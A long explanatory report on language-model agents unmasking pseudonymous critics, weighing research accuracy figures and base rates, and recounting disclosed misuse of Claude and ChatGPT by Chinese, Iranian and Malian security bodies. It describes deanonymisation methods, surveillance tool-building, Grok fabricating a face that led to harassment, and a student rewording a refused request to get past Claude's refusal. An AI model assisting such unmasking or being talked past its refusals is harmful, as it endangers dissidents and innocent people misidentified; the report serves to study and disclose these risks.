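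The programmers were probably easier to match because they kept returning to the same projects, while half of the ordinary users' conversations contained 45 words or fewer from the user. Pham and colleagues compared conversations by their embeddings and by short runs of characters, but didn't use a language model to reason over the closest matches. Using one might have improved the results, as it did on Hacker News.

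The largest test on real people had the lowest success rate. European Union law requires Google to share search data with competitors after removing identifying details. In *A Critical Appraisal and Motivated Intruder Test of A Search Dataset Anonymised* (d'Entremont, Pilgram and colleagues, 2026), a team of six spent three weeks trying to find named people in a sample of that data. They profiled 98,501 people in six countries, mostly speakers at conferences and other public events. Google's Gemini model then looked for searches that fitted each profile, such as a visiting speaker's search for their home university's login page.

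The team proposed matches for 1,972 people, and Google checked them against the accounts behind the searches. Of these, 93 were correct, 1,118 were wrong and 761 were unclear, so the team found 0.094% of the people it looked for. Each correct match took about three hours of work, or €105 at average European wages, not counting the cost of running Gemini.

Human review made the matches more accurate but reduced the number found. When someone reviewed Gemini's suggestions, 11.3% of the matches Google could judge were correct, and the team found 0.045% of its targets. Without review, 5.2% were correct, but the team found 0.122%. A government that wanted as many names as possible would skip the review and accuse many more of the wrong people.

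This result is weaker evidence about pseudonymous accounts than the headline figure suggests. Google had cut the data into fragments of at most three searches, with no links between them, whereas a blogger's posts all carry the same name, so clues build up over years. The team also couldn't use other data about its targets or look for people its members knew. Alphabet, Google's parent company, paid for the study and provided the computers, though it did not choose the methods of attack. Still, this is one of the few tests in which someone who knew the answers checked every proposed match, and it shows that an agent can do little with short, disconnected records.

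### From test subjects to dissidents

Most of the people in the successful experiments had not been hiding who they were. The Hacker News users had published their identity next to the posts that researchers later used to find them. The people behind the AgentDoxx interviews had linked to pages about their work when they introduced themselves on Reddit. An exile with a family to protect would try to leave out details such as their employer, city and conference talks.

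Lermen and colleagues accept that their tests probably overstate recall. But they argue that the rate of wrong guesses should hold outside the tests, because a well-calibrated system should not guess wrongly more often about strangers who reveal less. Wen and Li's results by occupation offer a partial check. Averaged over all their configurations, the models confidently and correctly named 51% of professors, whose publications and employers are easy to look up, and 6% of actors. Precision was 90% for professors and 48% for actors.

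These figures imply that the models gave about six confident wrong names per hundred interviews in both groups, which supports the claim that wrong guesses stay about as frequent. But the models gave so few right answers for actors that about half of the confident names in that group were wrong. The chance of finding a careful dissident may be low, and any name the system produces for one is much less reliable than the 90% or 99% precision in the experiments suggests. Reliability falls further when many of the accounts belong to people outside the pool.

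Journalists are a more relevant group, since governments often target them. The best configuration confidently and correctly named 48 of the 128 journalists in AgentDoxx. They were working journalists with public careers, which makes them more similar to the exiled columnist who secretly writes a second blog than to most people who complain about a government online.

Short posts with no personal details are harder to trace, unless the investigator already has a few suspects. *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (2026) tested whether models could use a scientific paper's title and abstract to pick its author from five experts on closely related topics. Two open-weight models picked the right author 40% and 42% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. Such a match is weak evidence against any one person, but police might use it to decide whose phone to seize first.

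No experiment has measured how well agents identify real people who are trying to hide from a government. Anthropic's harder tasks come closest, but a model wrote the posts, including the parts where the personas try to be careful. Real critics make different mistakes, and some make almost none. Hacker News and the Reddit forums in these tests are also in English, so the results may not hold for someone writing in Uyghur or Bambara. There may be fewer public pages to search in those languages, but a smaller community means fewer people to tell apart.

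A real government could be more successful than these researchers because it can use its own records, question a suspect's friends and watch an account for years. The researchers also had to protect the people they studied. Anthropic, for example, barred its models from searching for users' exact words when trying to locate them, and thinks the models would have done better without such limits.

Governments can also run newer models on old posts, and newer models have come out since the late-2025 ones that Lermen and colleagues used. On 143 of the AgentDoxx interviews, GPT-4.1 Mini, released in April 2025, identified 42.0% of the people using web search, while GPT-5.6 Terra, released in July 2026, identified 95.1% at its highest reasoning setting. This comparison exaggerates the pace of progress because GPT-4.1 Mini is a small model and Wen and Li chose interviews where at least one model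 could identify the person. But critics whom the 2025 models couldn't identify can't take back what they posted, and repeating a failed search costs only a few dollars.

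## How many people would be named wrongly?

Most precision figures so far come from tests in which every target had a match to find, which Lermen and colleagues call the best case for the attacker. Police who collect accounts that criticise a government have no guarantee that each account has a match. The owners may be foreigners, emigrants' children who appear in no register, people without a public profile, or groups who share a login. Any name the system gives for these accounts is wrong. A system with 90% precision in a test can therefore get most names wrong in use.

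### The base-rate formula

Lermen and colleagues calculate the effect from three rates:

- The true positive rate (TPR) is another name for recall.
- The false match rate (FMR) is the share of accounts with an owner in the pool for which the system names the wrong person.
- The false positive identification rate (FPIR) is the share of accounts with no owner in the pool for which the system names anyone.

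If π is the base rate, then

precision = (π × TPR) / (π × TPR + π × FMR + (1 − π) × FPIR)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that police run 100,000 accounts through the system and 1% of them, or 1,000, belong to someone in the pool. The system correctly names 400 of these owners (40%) and matches another 40 (4%) to the wrong person. It also wrongly names someone for 990 (1%) of the other 99,000 accounts. The police now have 1,430 names, of which 400 are right, a precision of 28%.

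The same system gives very different results at other base rates:

| Base rate | Right names | Wrong names | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 40,000 | 4,000 | 91% |
| 50% | 20,000 | 2,500 | 89% |
| 10% | 4,000 | 1,300 | 75% |
| 1% | 400 | 1,030 | 28% |
| 0.1% | 40 | 1,003 | 4% |

To reach 90% precision at a base rate of 1%, the system could give at most 44 wrong names alongside its 400 right ones. The false matches already account for 40 of those, so it could name someone for only about four of the 99,000 unmatched accounts.

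Police seldom know the base rate, but they can raise it by choosing accounts more carefully. If they compare a ministry's staff list only with accounts whose owners seem to work there, perhaps half of those owners will be on it. Searching a national ID database also raises the base rate, but it adds millions of people who might resemble the account's owner.

### The claim about one account in 10,000

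Lermen and colleagues tested unmatched accounts in one experiment, which split Reddit users' comments into an earlier and a later half. They added 5,000 users whose later halves were not in the pool, measured the three rates, and used the formula to calculate results for lower base rates. They report a recall of at least 9% at 90% precision when only one account in 10,000 has a match.

That result would require an error rate of at most about one wrong name per million unmatched accounts. Among 100 million accounts, 10,000 would have a match, and the method would find 900 of their owners. At 90% precision, it could name at most 100 people wrongly. The test had 5,000 unmatched accounts, so even one wrong name among them would be a rate 200 times too high. The 9% figure must therefore come from a confidence threshold at which the method named nobody in that group, so the formula used an error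 rate of exactly zero.

A method that made no errors in 5,000 attempts could still have a true error rate as high as 0.06%, by the common statistical rule of thumb that something that has not happened in n attempts may have a rate of up to 3/n. At 0.06%, the method would name about 60,000 people wrongly alongside the 900 it got right, a precision of 1.5%. This calculation is not in the paper, but it uses only the paper's formula and sample size. The true rate could also be far below 0.06%, but showing that it is under one in a million would take about three million unmatched accounts without an error. With 5,000 and no false matches, the test supports 9% recall at 90% precision only down to a base rate of roughly 6%.

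Lermen and colleagues warn that their estimates vary a lot at low base rates. This analysis also leaves out the tournament stage, their best way of ranking matches by confidence, because rerunning it enough times would have cost too much.

The study's appendix gives a reason to doubt that the true error rate is tiny. The researchers ranked all 10,000 accounts by how closely each one resembled its nearest candidate. The ranking was barely better than chance at placing accounts with a match above accounts without one. The language model that chose from the shortlist could not correct this, because its instructions asked for the number of the best match and did not let it answer "none".

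### Whether a careful system would abstain

Lermen and colleagues answer the general worry about naming people wrongly by appealing to calibration. A well-calibrated system's stated confidence matches how often it is right, so it should give no name when the evidence is thin. They conclude that its guesses are likely to be correct "independent of the setting".

That conclusion does not follow, because precision can fall while the rate of wrong guesses stays the same, as the results for actors in AgentDoxx showed. In the Hacker News test at 99% precision, the method named the wrong account for four or five of 987 people, or about 0.46%. If wrong guesses stayed that rare among 100,000 accounts, of which only one in 100 had a match, the method would give about 450 right names and 450 wrong ones. Its precision would fall from 99% to 50%.

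Wrong guesses might not stay that rare either. In the Hacker News test, every target had a match in the pool, so the right answer always competed with the lookalikes. If Marta Velk, the fictional engineer who blogs as Winter Pier, were missing from the Kestrian pool, her two former colleagues would be the best matches left. The system would have to determine that neither fits well enough, which is harder than picking the best of three.

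Models vary greatly in how well they judge whether a name is correct. Keeping only high-confidence names worked well for six configurations in AgentDoxx, but the label was much less reliable for other models. Wen and Li found that 97% of the names Gemini 3.1 Pro rated "very high" were correct, compared with 44% of those it rated "high". When they took web search away from DeepSeek-V4 Flash, the share of its names that it labelled high-confidence rose from 15% to 61%, although it had less evidence. A police officer who learned to trust one model's labels could be badly misled after switching to another.

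Everyone in AgentDoxx also had a public page to find, so even the good figures were measured at a base rate of 100%. On the real interviews that Anthropic published, only about six in ten of the confident identifications by Wen and Li's agent held up in repeated runs.

### Leads and visa refusals

A list with 28% precision can still be very useful to police. If checking a name takes five hours, the 1,430 names in the example would take 7,150 hours, which is less than a year's work for four analysts. Checking all 100,000 accounts at the same rate would take 250 analysts a year.

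The check helps only if it uses new evidence. Each person is on the list because they fit the clues in the posts, so an officer who rechecks those clues will find the same match. One of Marta's former colleagues did grow up in the valley, move to Lindhaven and work at the Waterworks. To clear him, the officer would need something the system had not used, such as phone records. In the example, that means collecting private data on 1,030 people who had not written the posts.

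An immigration officer might skip the check and refuse a visa. An applicant who isn't told the reason can't dispute it, and the officer never learns that the name was wrong. Such errors could continue for years without appearing in any statistics.

A correct name can still lead to the wrong person. Wen and Li counted an answer as correct if the name closely matched the target's, so their precision figures don't account for mix-ups between people who share a name. The Straits Times' *Online ‘witch hunt’ sweeps up Asians misidentified as Cornell rape accused* (2026) describes how online sleuths sent threats and abuse to people who shared a name with a man accused in a US lawsuit.

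AI tools can also give a crowd false evidence. In January 2026, people asked Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to show the face of a masked US immigration agent, and it generated a fake one. Brumfiel (2026) reported for the US broadcaster NPR that internet users then targeted two men named Steve Grove who had nothing to do with the case, one of whom was the publisher of a Minnesota newspaper. News organisations later identified the agent as someone else.

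### Arrests

Facial recognition provides the closest record of what happens when police act on automated matches. The software compares a picture of a suspect with a large pool of photographs and returns the most similar faces, even if the suspect is not in the pool. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* reports over a dozen wrongful arrests linked to the technology in recent years.

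In 2024, police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio for check fraud after a face recognition match. Prosecutors dropped the charges when he showed that he had not been at the bank. He says in his lawsuit that the department's own policy treats a match only as a lead. In November 2026 a federal judge let the suit proceed and wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI" (ID Tech, *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed*, 2026).

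A Tennessee woman spent six months in jail after a false facial recognition match, and her lawsuit alleges that police in North Dakota had no other evidence (McConvey 2026, *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*). McConvey's *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* attributes wrongful arrests in Florida to a similar practice, in which officers treated a list of candidates as grounds for arrest.

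Turkey made the same kind of mistake with far more people. After a failed coup in July 2016, the authorities treated using the encrypted messaging app ByLock as a sign of loyalty to Fethullah Gülen, the US-based cleric they blamed for it. They identified 215,000 users and investigated more than 23,000, according to Reuters' *Turkey to review 11,480 cases linked to app used by coup suspects* (2017).

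In December 2017, Ankara prosecutors said that 11,480 phone numbers had connected to ByLock only because another app had redirected them. According to Privacy International's *A single line of computer code*, a line of code in other apps had opened a one-pixel window onto ByLock's website, so phones contacted it without their owners noticing. If all 11,480 were among the 215,000 identifications, about 5% of those identifications were wrong. That would be an excellent error rate in most of the unmasking experiments.

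The chief prosecutor said he would ask courts to free about 1,000 prisoners if there was no other evidence against them, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Ankara prosecutor demands release of 1,000 FETÖ suspects after Bylock investigation*. Many of the wrongly accused had spent months in prison by then, and some had killed themselves.

The European Court of Human Rights' *Judgment concerning Türkiye* (2023) found that Turkey had violated a convicted man's right to a fair trial, and that the way its judges handled ByLock evidence was a systemic problem. *ECHR finds rights violations in 2,440 'ByLock' cases*, by the Turkish legal group MLSA, reports that the court later found violations in the cases of 2,440 more people. These rulings concern people convicted as ByLock users, not those whom the stray code had redirected.

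### Why a repressive state may accept mistakes

Osorio could prove where he had been, get the charges dropped and sue the detective. Someone whom police accuse of writing an anonymous blog has the harder task of proving they didn't write it, perhaps before a judge who answers to the government, in which case the officers lose little by being wrong.

A security service may even gain from arresting the wrong person. The arrest gives it the person's phone, and the messages on it may lead to the real author. The arrest also frightens friends and colleagues who hold the same opinions, whether or not the prisoner wrote anything. A service that thinks this way would set a low confidence threshold, because missing a critic is worse for it than jailing a bystander.

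But wrong arrests harm the state too. They use up officers' time while the real author keeps posting, and they create grievances among people who had none. They can also weaken the threat of arrest, because people have less reason to stay silent if silent people go to prison as often as critics.

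## How do Chinese security bodies use language models against critics?

In the cases that Anthropic and OpenAI have disclosed since early 2025, Chinese police, intelligence officers and contractors mostly used language models for office work. They wrote reports about people they could already name, sorted news and posts by political sensitivity, and drafted proposals for larger systems. A few tried to identify unknown people or groups, but no model is known to have produced the real name of an anonymous critic in any of the disclosed cases. Still, a security service that can tolerate wrong arrests has little reason not to try unmasking critics with a language model.

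Most of this evidence comes from the two companies' reports. Their investigators can study what a suspicious user typed and what the model answered, but they usually can't see what the user did with the answer, or any work done with an open-weight model on a police computer. The companies also choose what to publish. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, describes the most notable and novel cases the company found, not typical ones.

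### Watching, ranking and naming

The word "surveillance" covers three activities that are easy to confuse. The fictional Kestrian security service is watching a known critic if it collects the speeches and travel plans of an exiled opposition leader. It is ranking posts or people for attention if it has a model score 20,000 posts by exiles so that an officer reads only the worst fifty, or sort a list of emigrants by how much trouble they might cause. It is trying to identify an unknown account owner only when it asks who writes under the name Winter Pier.

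A model can be good at watching and ranking critics but useless at identifying anonymous ones. Ranking can still lead to identification, because it picks out the accounts worth the few dollars an agent costs. Watching often requires no identification, since many of the critics who most annoy a government write under their own names.

### Files on known critics

A local state security bureau, part of China's civilian intelligence service, had Claude write daily "situational awareness" briefings on activists and organisations abroad. A program scraped a fixed list of civil society outlets, and Claude wrote up the results in a government template. The targets of this and related work included pro-democracy figures from Hong Kong, organisers of Tiananmen commemorations and Uyghur advocacy groups. The briefings classed major human rights organisations as hostile forces.

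The bureau also asked for the gathering point, route and end point of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver, the venues of Uyghur cultural events in Turkey, and details of screenings by the Oslo Freedom Forum, a human rights conference. Anthropic considers these requests the most serious part of the case because they resemble scouting a location before an operation, though it reports no operation that followed. The bureau then wrote up its method as a manual for colleagues, with a prompt telling Claude to act as an intelligence analyst serving the state.

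Anthropic groups the bureau with two other users, a municipal cyber police unit and a police academy student, under "stability maintenance", the party-state's term for suppressing unrest and dissent. It links the cluster to municipal police and state security bodies but doesn't state how confident it is in that link. It describes the cyber police user as a unit in one place and as an individual analyst in another. Two of the three users shared a commercial VPN server, which by itself is weak evidence of a connection because many customers use such servers.

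The cyber police unit used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to extract material from web pages, query a government surveillance database and send supervisors daily reports on politically sensitive incidents. One of the accounts the unit followed was "Teacher Li Is Not Your Teacher", which republishes protest footage and censored news from China on X. Its owner, Li Ying, is a public figure, so the unit did not need to identify him. The database connection may matter more in the long run, because police could also search its records for the people behind anonymous accounts, although Anthropic does not report that the unit did this.

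A separate group of accounts produced files on religious figures. The targets, some of them private citizens, included Catholic cardinals in Asia, the leadership of the Presbyterian Church in Taiwan, the Tibetan administration in exile and followers of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans. Anthropic believes these accounts belonged to an intelligence operation aligned with the Chinese government. The targets matched the priorities of the party-state's religious affairs bodies, and one user disclosed being an information security officer for the Chinese state.

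Claude read sources in several languages and filled in Chinese templates for personnel files, investigators' "clue reports" and daily digests. Each file had to list the person's activities relating to China, any scandals, and a *zhuashou* ("grab handle"), something that gives the state leverage over them. The operator also collected birth dates, birthplaces, immigration dates and social media usernames. An agent that unmasks anonymous critics uses the same facts to find a name, but this operator started with the name. If any of the usernames were pseudonymous, the operator was linking in the opposite direction, from a known person to a pseudonymous account, but Anthropic does not say whether any were.

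According to Anthropic, this unit once had many teams of analysts and is now a single office that produces thousands of investigations a month. The case study describes one operator running four lines of work. If that operator produced even 2,000 investigations a month, each took about five minutes of working time on average, so most were probably short summaries that nobody checked closely.

### What happens to the people in the files

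OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes in the most detail how Chinese police use information about critics. It concerns one ChatGPT account, which OpenAI linked to a person associated with Chinese law enforcement. The user asked ChatGPT to polish status reports on "cyber special operations", covert campaigns against critics in China and abroad. According to one report, the user's province alone had 300 operators, and other reports mentioned similar teams elsewhere.

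The reports mentioned more than 100 tactics. Operators filed false complaints to get dissidents' accounts suspended, harassed their families, spread fake obituaries of a living activist, and posted sensitive personal information about more than 20 dissidents on a website. According to the user, operators once posed as US immigration officials and warned a dissident that their public statements had broken the law.

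OpenAI found public traces of some of this. One status report described a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, now Japan's prime minister, and the campaign's unusual hashtag appeared on X and two other platforms beside memes attacking her. The fake obituaries did spread in August 2023. Outsiders could not check other claims, and someone reporting to superiors has reason to exaggerate. Even by the user's own figures, engagement was low. Of more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms, fewer than 150 received over 300 shares or comments.

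ChatGPT played a small part, mostly editing text. It refused to plan the campaign against Takaichi, which went ahead anyway. According to the status reports, teams used other models for monitoring, profiling and translation, and the province had experimented with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, two Chinese open-weight language models, on its own machines. OpenAI could not confirm these claims.

In June 2026 OpenAI described two more groups of accounts in *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*. The operators of the first were probably the social media team of a private Chinese technology company working for provincial governments. They mostly produced propaganda about American data centres, but they also asked for public information about Li Ying and for insults to post at his account. These are OpenAI's most recent Chinese cases, since its October report dealt with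 Russian and Iranian accounts, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026).

### Ranking posts and people

The first Chinese surveillance case that OpenAI disclosed, in *Operation "Peer Review"* (2025), involved a cluster of ChatGPT accounts, probably in China. Their operators wrote sales pitches for an AI assistant that would read X, Facebook, YouTube, Instagram, Telegram and Reddit, pick out conversations about Chinese politics, especially calls to join human rights demonstrations, and pass them to the authorities. They also had ChatGPT proofread claims that their findings had already gone to Chinese embassies and to intelligence agents monitoring protests in the United States, Germany and the United Kingdom.

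ChatGPT helped with the brochure and the code, but the model most often named in the code for reading the posts was Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta. A model of that size can tell whether a post announces a protest and costs very little to run on millions of posts, but it would be a poor choice for working out who wrote them. OpenAI saw no evidence that the tool ran on its own models and could not see whether anyone used it elsewhere.

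OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes two users who asked ChatGPT for documents about surveillance systems. One wanted promotional material for a social media "probe" that would scan six platforms for extremist speech and for ethnic, religious and political content, supposedly for a government client. The other, who probably had a connection to a government entity, asked for a proposal for a "High-Risk Uyghur-Related Inflow Warning Model". It would compare transport bookings with police records and warn of travel by people in that category, which the proposal did not define. This system would rank people instead of posts, and it would not need to unmask anyone because the bookings would include names. OpenAI could not tell whether anyone had built either system, and it thought these were individuals using ChatGPT on their own, not agencies adopting it.

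The contractor in Anthropic's report had a working system that used Claude to score 15 to 30 or more foreign news articles a day by political sensitivity and rewrite them as briefings for officials. Claude followed wording rules, such as putting "human rights violations" in scare quotes. The briefings catalogued dissidents, labour and student activists, ethnic minorities and Taiwanese politicians as threats to stability, so the contractor was also watching known critics. Some briefings recommended enforcement measures that only a government could take.

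Anthropic has medium confidence that the actor was a contractor with government clients rather than a state body, and high confidence that the same actor ran both account clusters. One person could read 30 articles in a morning, so the model probably helped less with reading than with producing a correctly worded document every day with almost no staff.

The police academy student first tried to have Claude process and write a weekly "stability maintenance" report, which it refused to do. After rewording the request, the student obtained guidance that named ten private Chinese citizens and assigned them to kinds of "control", including stopping them from petitioning, summoning them for a coercive "talk", and closely monitoring their movements and communications. Petitioning, or taking a complaint to higher authorities, is legal in China, but local officials often try to prevent it.

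Anthropic does not say where the ten names came from. The most likely source is the material the student wanted to put in the report. If so, the model helped decide what to do with the ten people but did not identify them. It is also unknown whether any officer acted on the guidance.

The second group of accounts in OpenAI's June 2026 report asked ChatGPT to design a larger system that would scrape "harmful" information posted by "key persons", the police term for people on a watchlist, download their videos for analysis and send out risk alerts. ChatGPT gave about 500 words of general advice on storing and managing data, but didn't explain how to collect it. The accounts' vocabulary resembled that of China's public security system, though OpenAI couldn't establish where the operators worked.

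### Profiling people before they dissent

Every person in these cases had already posted, petitioned, organised or belonged to a group that the state distrusts. Researchers at the Chinese company Geedge Networks wanted to find people earlier. Geedge sells a commercial version of the Great Firewall, which filters China's internet traffic. *Geedge Cases* (Sheffey, Zohaib and colleagues, 2026) reports that a leak in September 2025 exposed 572 GiB of documents, source code and software from Geedge and the related MESA Lab.

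Geedge and MESA are close to the Chinese state's censors. GFW Report's *Geedge & MESA Leak* places them in an important branch of the Great Firewall's research and development. American academics later found that Geedge's products share source code with the Firewall, as Cimpanu (2026) reported in *Academics find source code overlaps between Geedge and China's Great Firewall*.

*China's Surveillance Moves Overseas* (Benson and Goldstein, 2026) analyses minutes and progress reports from Geedge's research teams. The teams were exploring how language models could combine intercepted data about a person, including location history, social ties and browsing. They wanted to connect people's physical movements to their online activity in real time, build profiles of those they considered "harmful", and anticipate what they might do next and with whom. According to Tibetan Review, minutes from February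 5, 2024, refer to building profiles to "identify their intent".

The researchers were short of computing power. In 2024, the last year the leak covers, they discussed "GPU limitations" and turned towards knowledge graphs, which are databases of people, places and things and the links between them. These need much less computation than a language model reading raw traffic. The researchers also looked for ways to get more out of their existing Nvidia A800 chips. Barnes (2026) also reported in the New York Times article *China Aims A.I. at Predicting Who Could Pose a Political Risk* that the company struggled to develop the technology while US chip restrictions were in place.

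No public evidence shows that Geedge deployed the predictive system. Benson and Goldstein write that its capabilities "remain unclear" and that its predictions may be less accurate than its designers hoped. Zukas (2026), in *China Turns AI Into a Tool for Predicting Political Risk*, an article on a VPN company's blog, also notes the lack of evidence. The leak doesn't show what happened afterwards, and language models have become much cheaper and more capable since 2024.

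Even Geedge's customers would find it hard to measure the system's accuracy. If police detain someone whom the system expects to organise a protest, and no protest follows, the prediction looks correct whether or not the person was going to organise one. If police detained the wrong person as Winter Pier, the mistake could at least come to light when Winter Pier posted again.

Geedge's project in Xinjiang, the region where most Uyghurs live, was further along. One of its systems, Cyber Narrator, could graph a person's relationships from their contacts, online groups and use of apps and websites, according to Global Voices' *How a Chinese company exports the Great Firewall to autocratic regimes* (2025). The project also included alerts for when a targeted person entered a certain area, changed SIM cards, called abroad or used foreign social media. None of these functions requires a language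 model. They mainly serve to monitor people the police have already chosen, though the system can also map unusual gatherings, which could draw attention to new people.

Benson and Goldstein's team examined documents from GoLaxy, a Beijing firm that claims to have worked for Chinese intelligence and the military, and found another use of profiles. GoLaxy collected social media data on targeted users, then used AI personas to engage and manipulate them. Doing this to a pseudonymous account doesn't require knowing its owner's name.

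### Attempts to find out who someone is

Two ChatGPT users who OpenAI believed had links to Chinese government entities made requests that were close to unmasking critics. One asked the model to identify the funders of an X account critical of the Chinese government, and the other asked it to identify the organisers of a petition in Mongolia. ChatGPT returned only public information, which did not identify the funders or the organisers. OpenAI compares some of this work to using a search engine, and nothing suggests that either user gave the model a large set of posts to analyse, which the agents in the successful experiments had.

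A recruitment operation in Syria came closest to actual linkage. An actor working in Chinese used Claude to track Uyghurs there, including members of armed units that had recently joined the new Syrian army and that China designates as terrorist. Anthropic describes the operation as aligned with the Chinese government. It judges with low confidence that the actor was a contractor for state security rather than a state security body.

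The actor used other software to copy messages in bulk from more than 100 WhatsApp groups and dozens of Telegram channels. Claude then converted the messages into structured Chinese records, matched identities across platforms, mapped people's connections and looked for weaknesses such as money trouble, separation from family and disillusionment. The actor focused particularly on people with relatives still in Xinjiang, whom Chinese police could threaten.

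The actor, who did not know Arabic, then approached people in Syria who might have access to the armed units. Claude rated how approachable the candidates were, wrote messages in Syrian Arabic and translated the replies as they arrived. It also played an Arabic-speaking expert who checked that the messages were convincing. The actor offered money for information about the units. Claude declined some requests, including one for covert interrogation. Anthropic does not report whether anyone agreed to inform.

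In June 2025, OpenAI had already disclosed an operation that claimed to run "social engineering designed to recruit intelligence sources", according to GBH's *OpenAI takes down covert operations tied to China and other countries* (2025).

Matching identities across platforms is a form of linkage, but Anthropic doesn't say whether any match produced a legal name. It may only have connected a WhatsApp account to a Telegram one, and a recruiter can pay an informant known only by a nickname. The actor also had much better material than a stranger's public posts. People speak more freely in private groups, and WhatsApp groups have traditionally shown members each other's phone numbers, which can identify someone without a model.

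The same actor planned to discredit journalists in the Uyghur diaspora and get their accounts suspended through mass complaints. Chinese police also used false complaints in the "cyber special operations". OpenAI says those tactics aimed to "identify, pressure, disrupt, and silence" critics, but most of the ones it lists don't require knowing who the critic is. If enough complaints succeed, an anonymous critic loses the account and its followers even if the police don't know who owns it.

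Police did have a name in one case, where a status report described the arrest and interrogation of a young woman in China suspected of posting a pro-Taiwan tweet. X does not follow China's real-name rules, so someone must have linked the account to her, correctly or not, but OpenAI does not say how. Police could have searched her phone, heard from an informant or hired a contractor like those that traced Twitter accounts years before language models could help.

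Police could also have used network records. Inside China, X is reachable only through a circumvention tool such as a VPN. Suppose that 5% of a city's million internet users have one running at any moment. If an anonymous account posts four times, and VPN use at each of those times is independent, only about six people would by chance have had one running all four times. A fifth post would probably leave just the author. In practice, more people would remain on the list, because some leave a VPN on all day and would match every post. Still, a system that records who uses circumvention tools, as Geedge's did in Xinjiang, could shorten a list of suspects without analyzing anything they wrote.

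Chinese police may therefore have little need for language models to unmask people at home. They have more need abroad, where they can't see the network or compel the platform. If they do use models for this, they have good reason to avoid Claude and ChatGPT, whose providers may notice and publish what they find. The Chinese open-weight models that did so well in AgentDoxx carry no such risk when police run them on their own computers.

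The officers in these cases were not very careful, however. One sent an American company detailed reports on secret operations, and a state security bureau used another company's model to help write its internal manual. If Chinese agencies had routinely used language models to unmask critics by mid-2026, some officer would probably have tried it with Claude or ChatGPT too. But Anthropic and OpenAI might have missed such a request, especially if the officer had split the work into harmless-looking steps, or they might have chosen not to publish it.

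## How have Iran and Mali built language models into state surveillance?

The Iranian and Malian users whose accounts Anthropic banned between January and July 2026 mostly had Claude write programs that collect identities, look up phone numbers and compile files on citizens, whereas the Chinese officers and contractors it caught mostly wanted documents.

A surveillance service can use a language model to analyze evidence or to write software. If the fictional Kestrian service gives a model Winter Pier's 600 posts and asks who wrote them, the name it produces is only as reliable as its reasoning. If the service instead asks for a program that searches the SIM register, the model may never receive a critic's name, and the service can keep using the program after the conversation ends.

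Nearly all public information about these systems comes from Anthropic. As in the Chinese cases, the company could see little of what officers did with the finished product.

### Two Iranian units and one set of files

Sixteen of the banned accounts belonged to two Iranian units. Anthropic has high confidence that both were associated with paramilitary domestic security bodies, because they produced material for state security customers and responded to requests from senior officials. The units shared no code or staff, but both fed a central system called Arman, where provincial offices store their surveillance cases.

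A person's file in Arman contained a national ID number, beliefs, criminal record, social media accounts and an "action" tab. Anthropic does not say what officers entered under that tab. The file linked social media accounts to an ID number, so once one officer identified who ran an account, officers in other provinces would not have to repeat the work. They would also see any wrong match.

The first unit belonged to an organisation with seven departments and offices across the provinces. It claimed to keep a database of Iranians' identity records and to have surveilled and profiled 6,388 people in one year. Some may have been job applicants, because the units also vetted candidates for official posts.

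This unit had Claude build a web interface for Arman from the system's source code, which gave an American company part of a state surveillance system. The other unit independently used Claude to solve the same technical and usability problems with Arman. The clumsy software had presumably been slowing officers down in more than one province.

### Tools that lead from an account to a name

The second unit, based in the city of Qom, used Claude to do its engineering work. Its main product was a Firefox extension called al-Najm al-thāqib, "the piercing star", a phrase from the Quran. The extension was disguised as a prayer-time utility, and a member of the unit used it to collect users' identities in bulk from major social networks. Anthropic does not say whether anyone outside the unit installed it.

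The Qom unit also had Claude build one tool to identify the owners of messaging accounts, another to identify people from their phone numbers, and a fake web page that collected national ID numbers. A fourth tool filed mass complaints against Telegram accounts, a tactic Chinese police also used to silence critics without identifying them. Other operators used these tools to surveil and profile Iranians. Anthropic does not report how often the tools identified the right person.

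None of these programs is known to read someone's posts and reason about who wrote them, as Lermen and colleagues' agents did. They speed up older ways of identifying people, through records and phishing. These methods could work better than analyzing posts when the writer is careful. Marta Velk can stop mentioning the tram, but if she registered Winter Pier's messaging account with her own phone number, a program that can look up the number could still identify her.

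### Thirty-nine accounts from 155,216 tweets

The first unit also gave Claude 155,216 tweets and asked it to assess what the unit regarded as opposition sentiment. The unit then ran a social network analysis, which maps who interacts with whom and shows which accounts matter most in a group. This produced a list of 39 opposition and diaspora accounts to monitor.

Someone who spent ten seconds on each tweet would need about 430 hours, or nearly 11 working weeks, to read them all. However, this was a ranking task that produced a list of accounts. Anthropic does not say how many of the 39 accounts were pseudonymous or whether the unit later identified any of their owners.

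Together, the two units had most of the capabilities needed to unmask critics in large numbers. One could choose the accounts, the other had tools for finding their owners, and Arman had a place to record the result. But no public evidence shows that any critic went through all three steps, and the units shared no staff or code, which makes a smooth handover between them less likely.

Claude refused the units' explicit requests for profiling and propaganda, but Anthropic's safeguards let through many requests for surveillance software, which can look like ordinary office programming.

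### Profiles of Israelis and the Jewish diaspora

Another actor, who Anthropic says is connected to Iran, used Claude to build and run an automated profiling tool. It gathered public information about hundreds of people in Israel and the Jewish diaspora, including government officials, private individuals and people connected with Jewish organisations. The actor wanted intelligence reports on Israelis and Americans.

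The tool added to what the actor knew about people already on its list of targets. Like the Chinese files on religious figures, it did not involve identifying anonymous people. The same actor also used Claude to disguise malicious software, so it could have used the profiles to choose whom to hack, though Anthropic reports the two activities as separate.

The user of another account with an Iranian connection was writing software for Iranian state systems, and had Claude design parts of a domestic surveillance platform that would combine automatic number plate recognition with the interception of mobile phone identifiers. Each method covers a weakness of the other, since a plate identifies a car but not who is in it, and a phone may belong to a passenger.

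The user also analysed a same-day copy of a private Telegram group and mapped the relationships among its 244 members. Anthropic does not say how the user got the copy. Any member, or an officer with a member's unlocked phone, could have made it.

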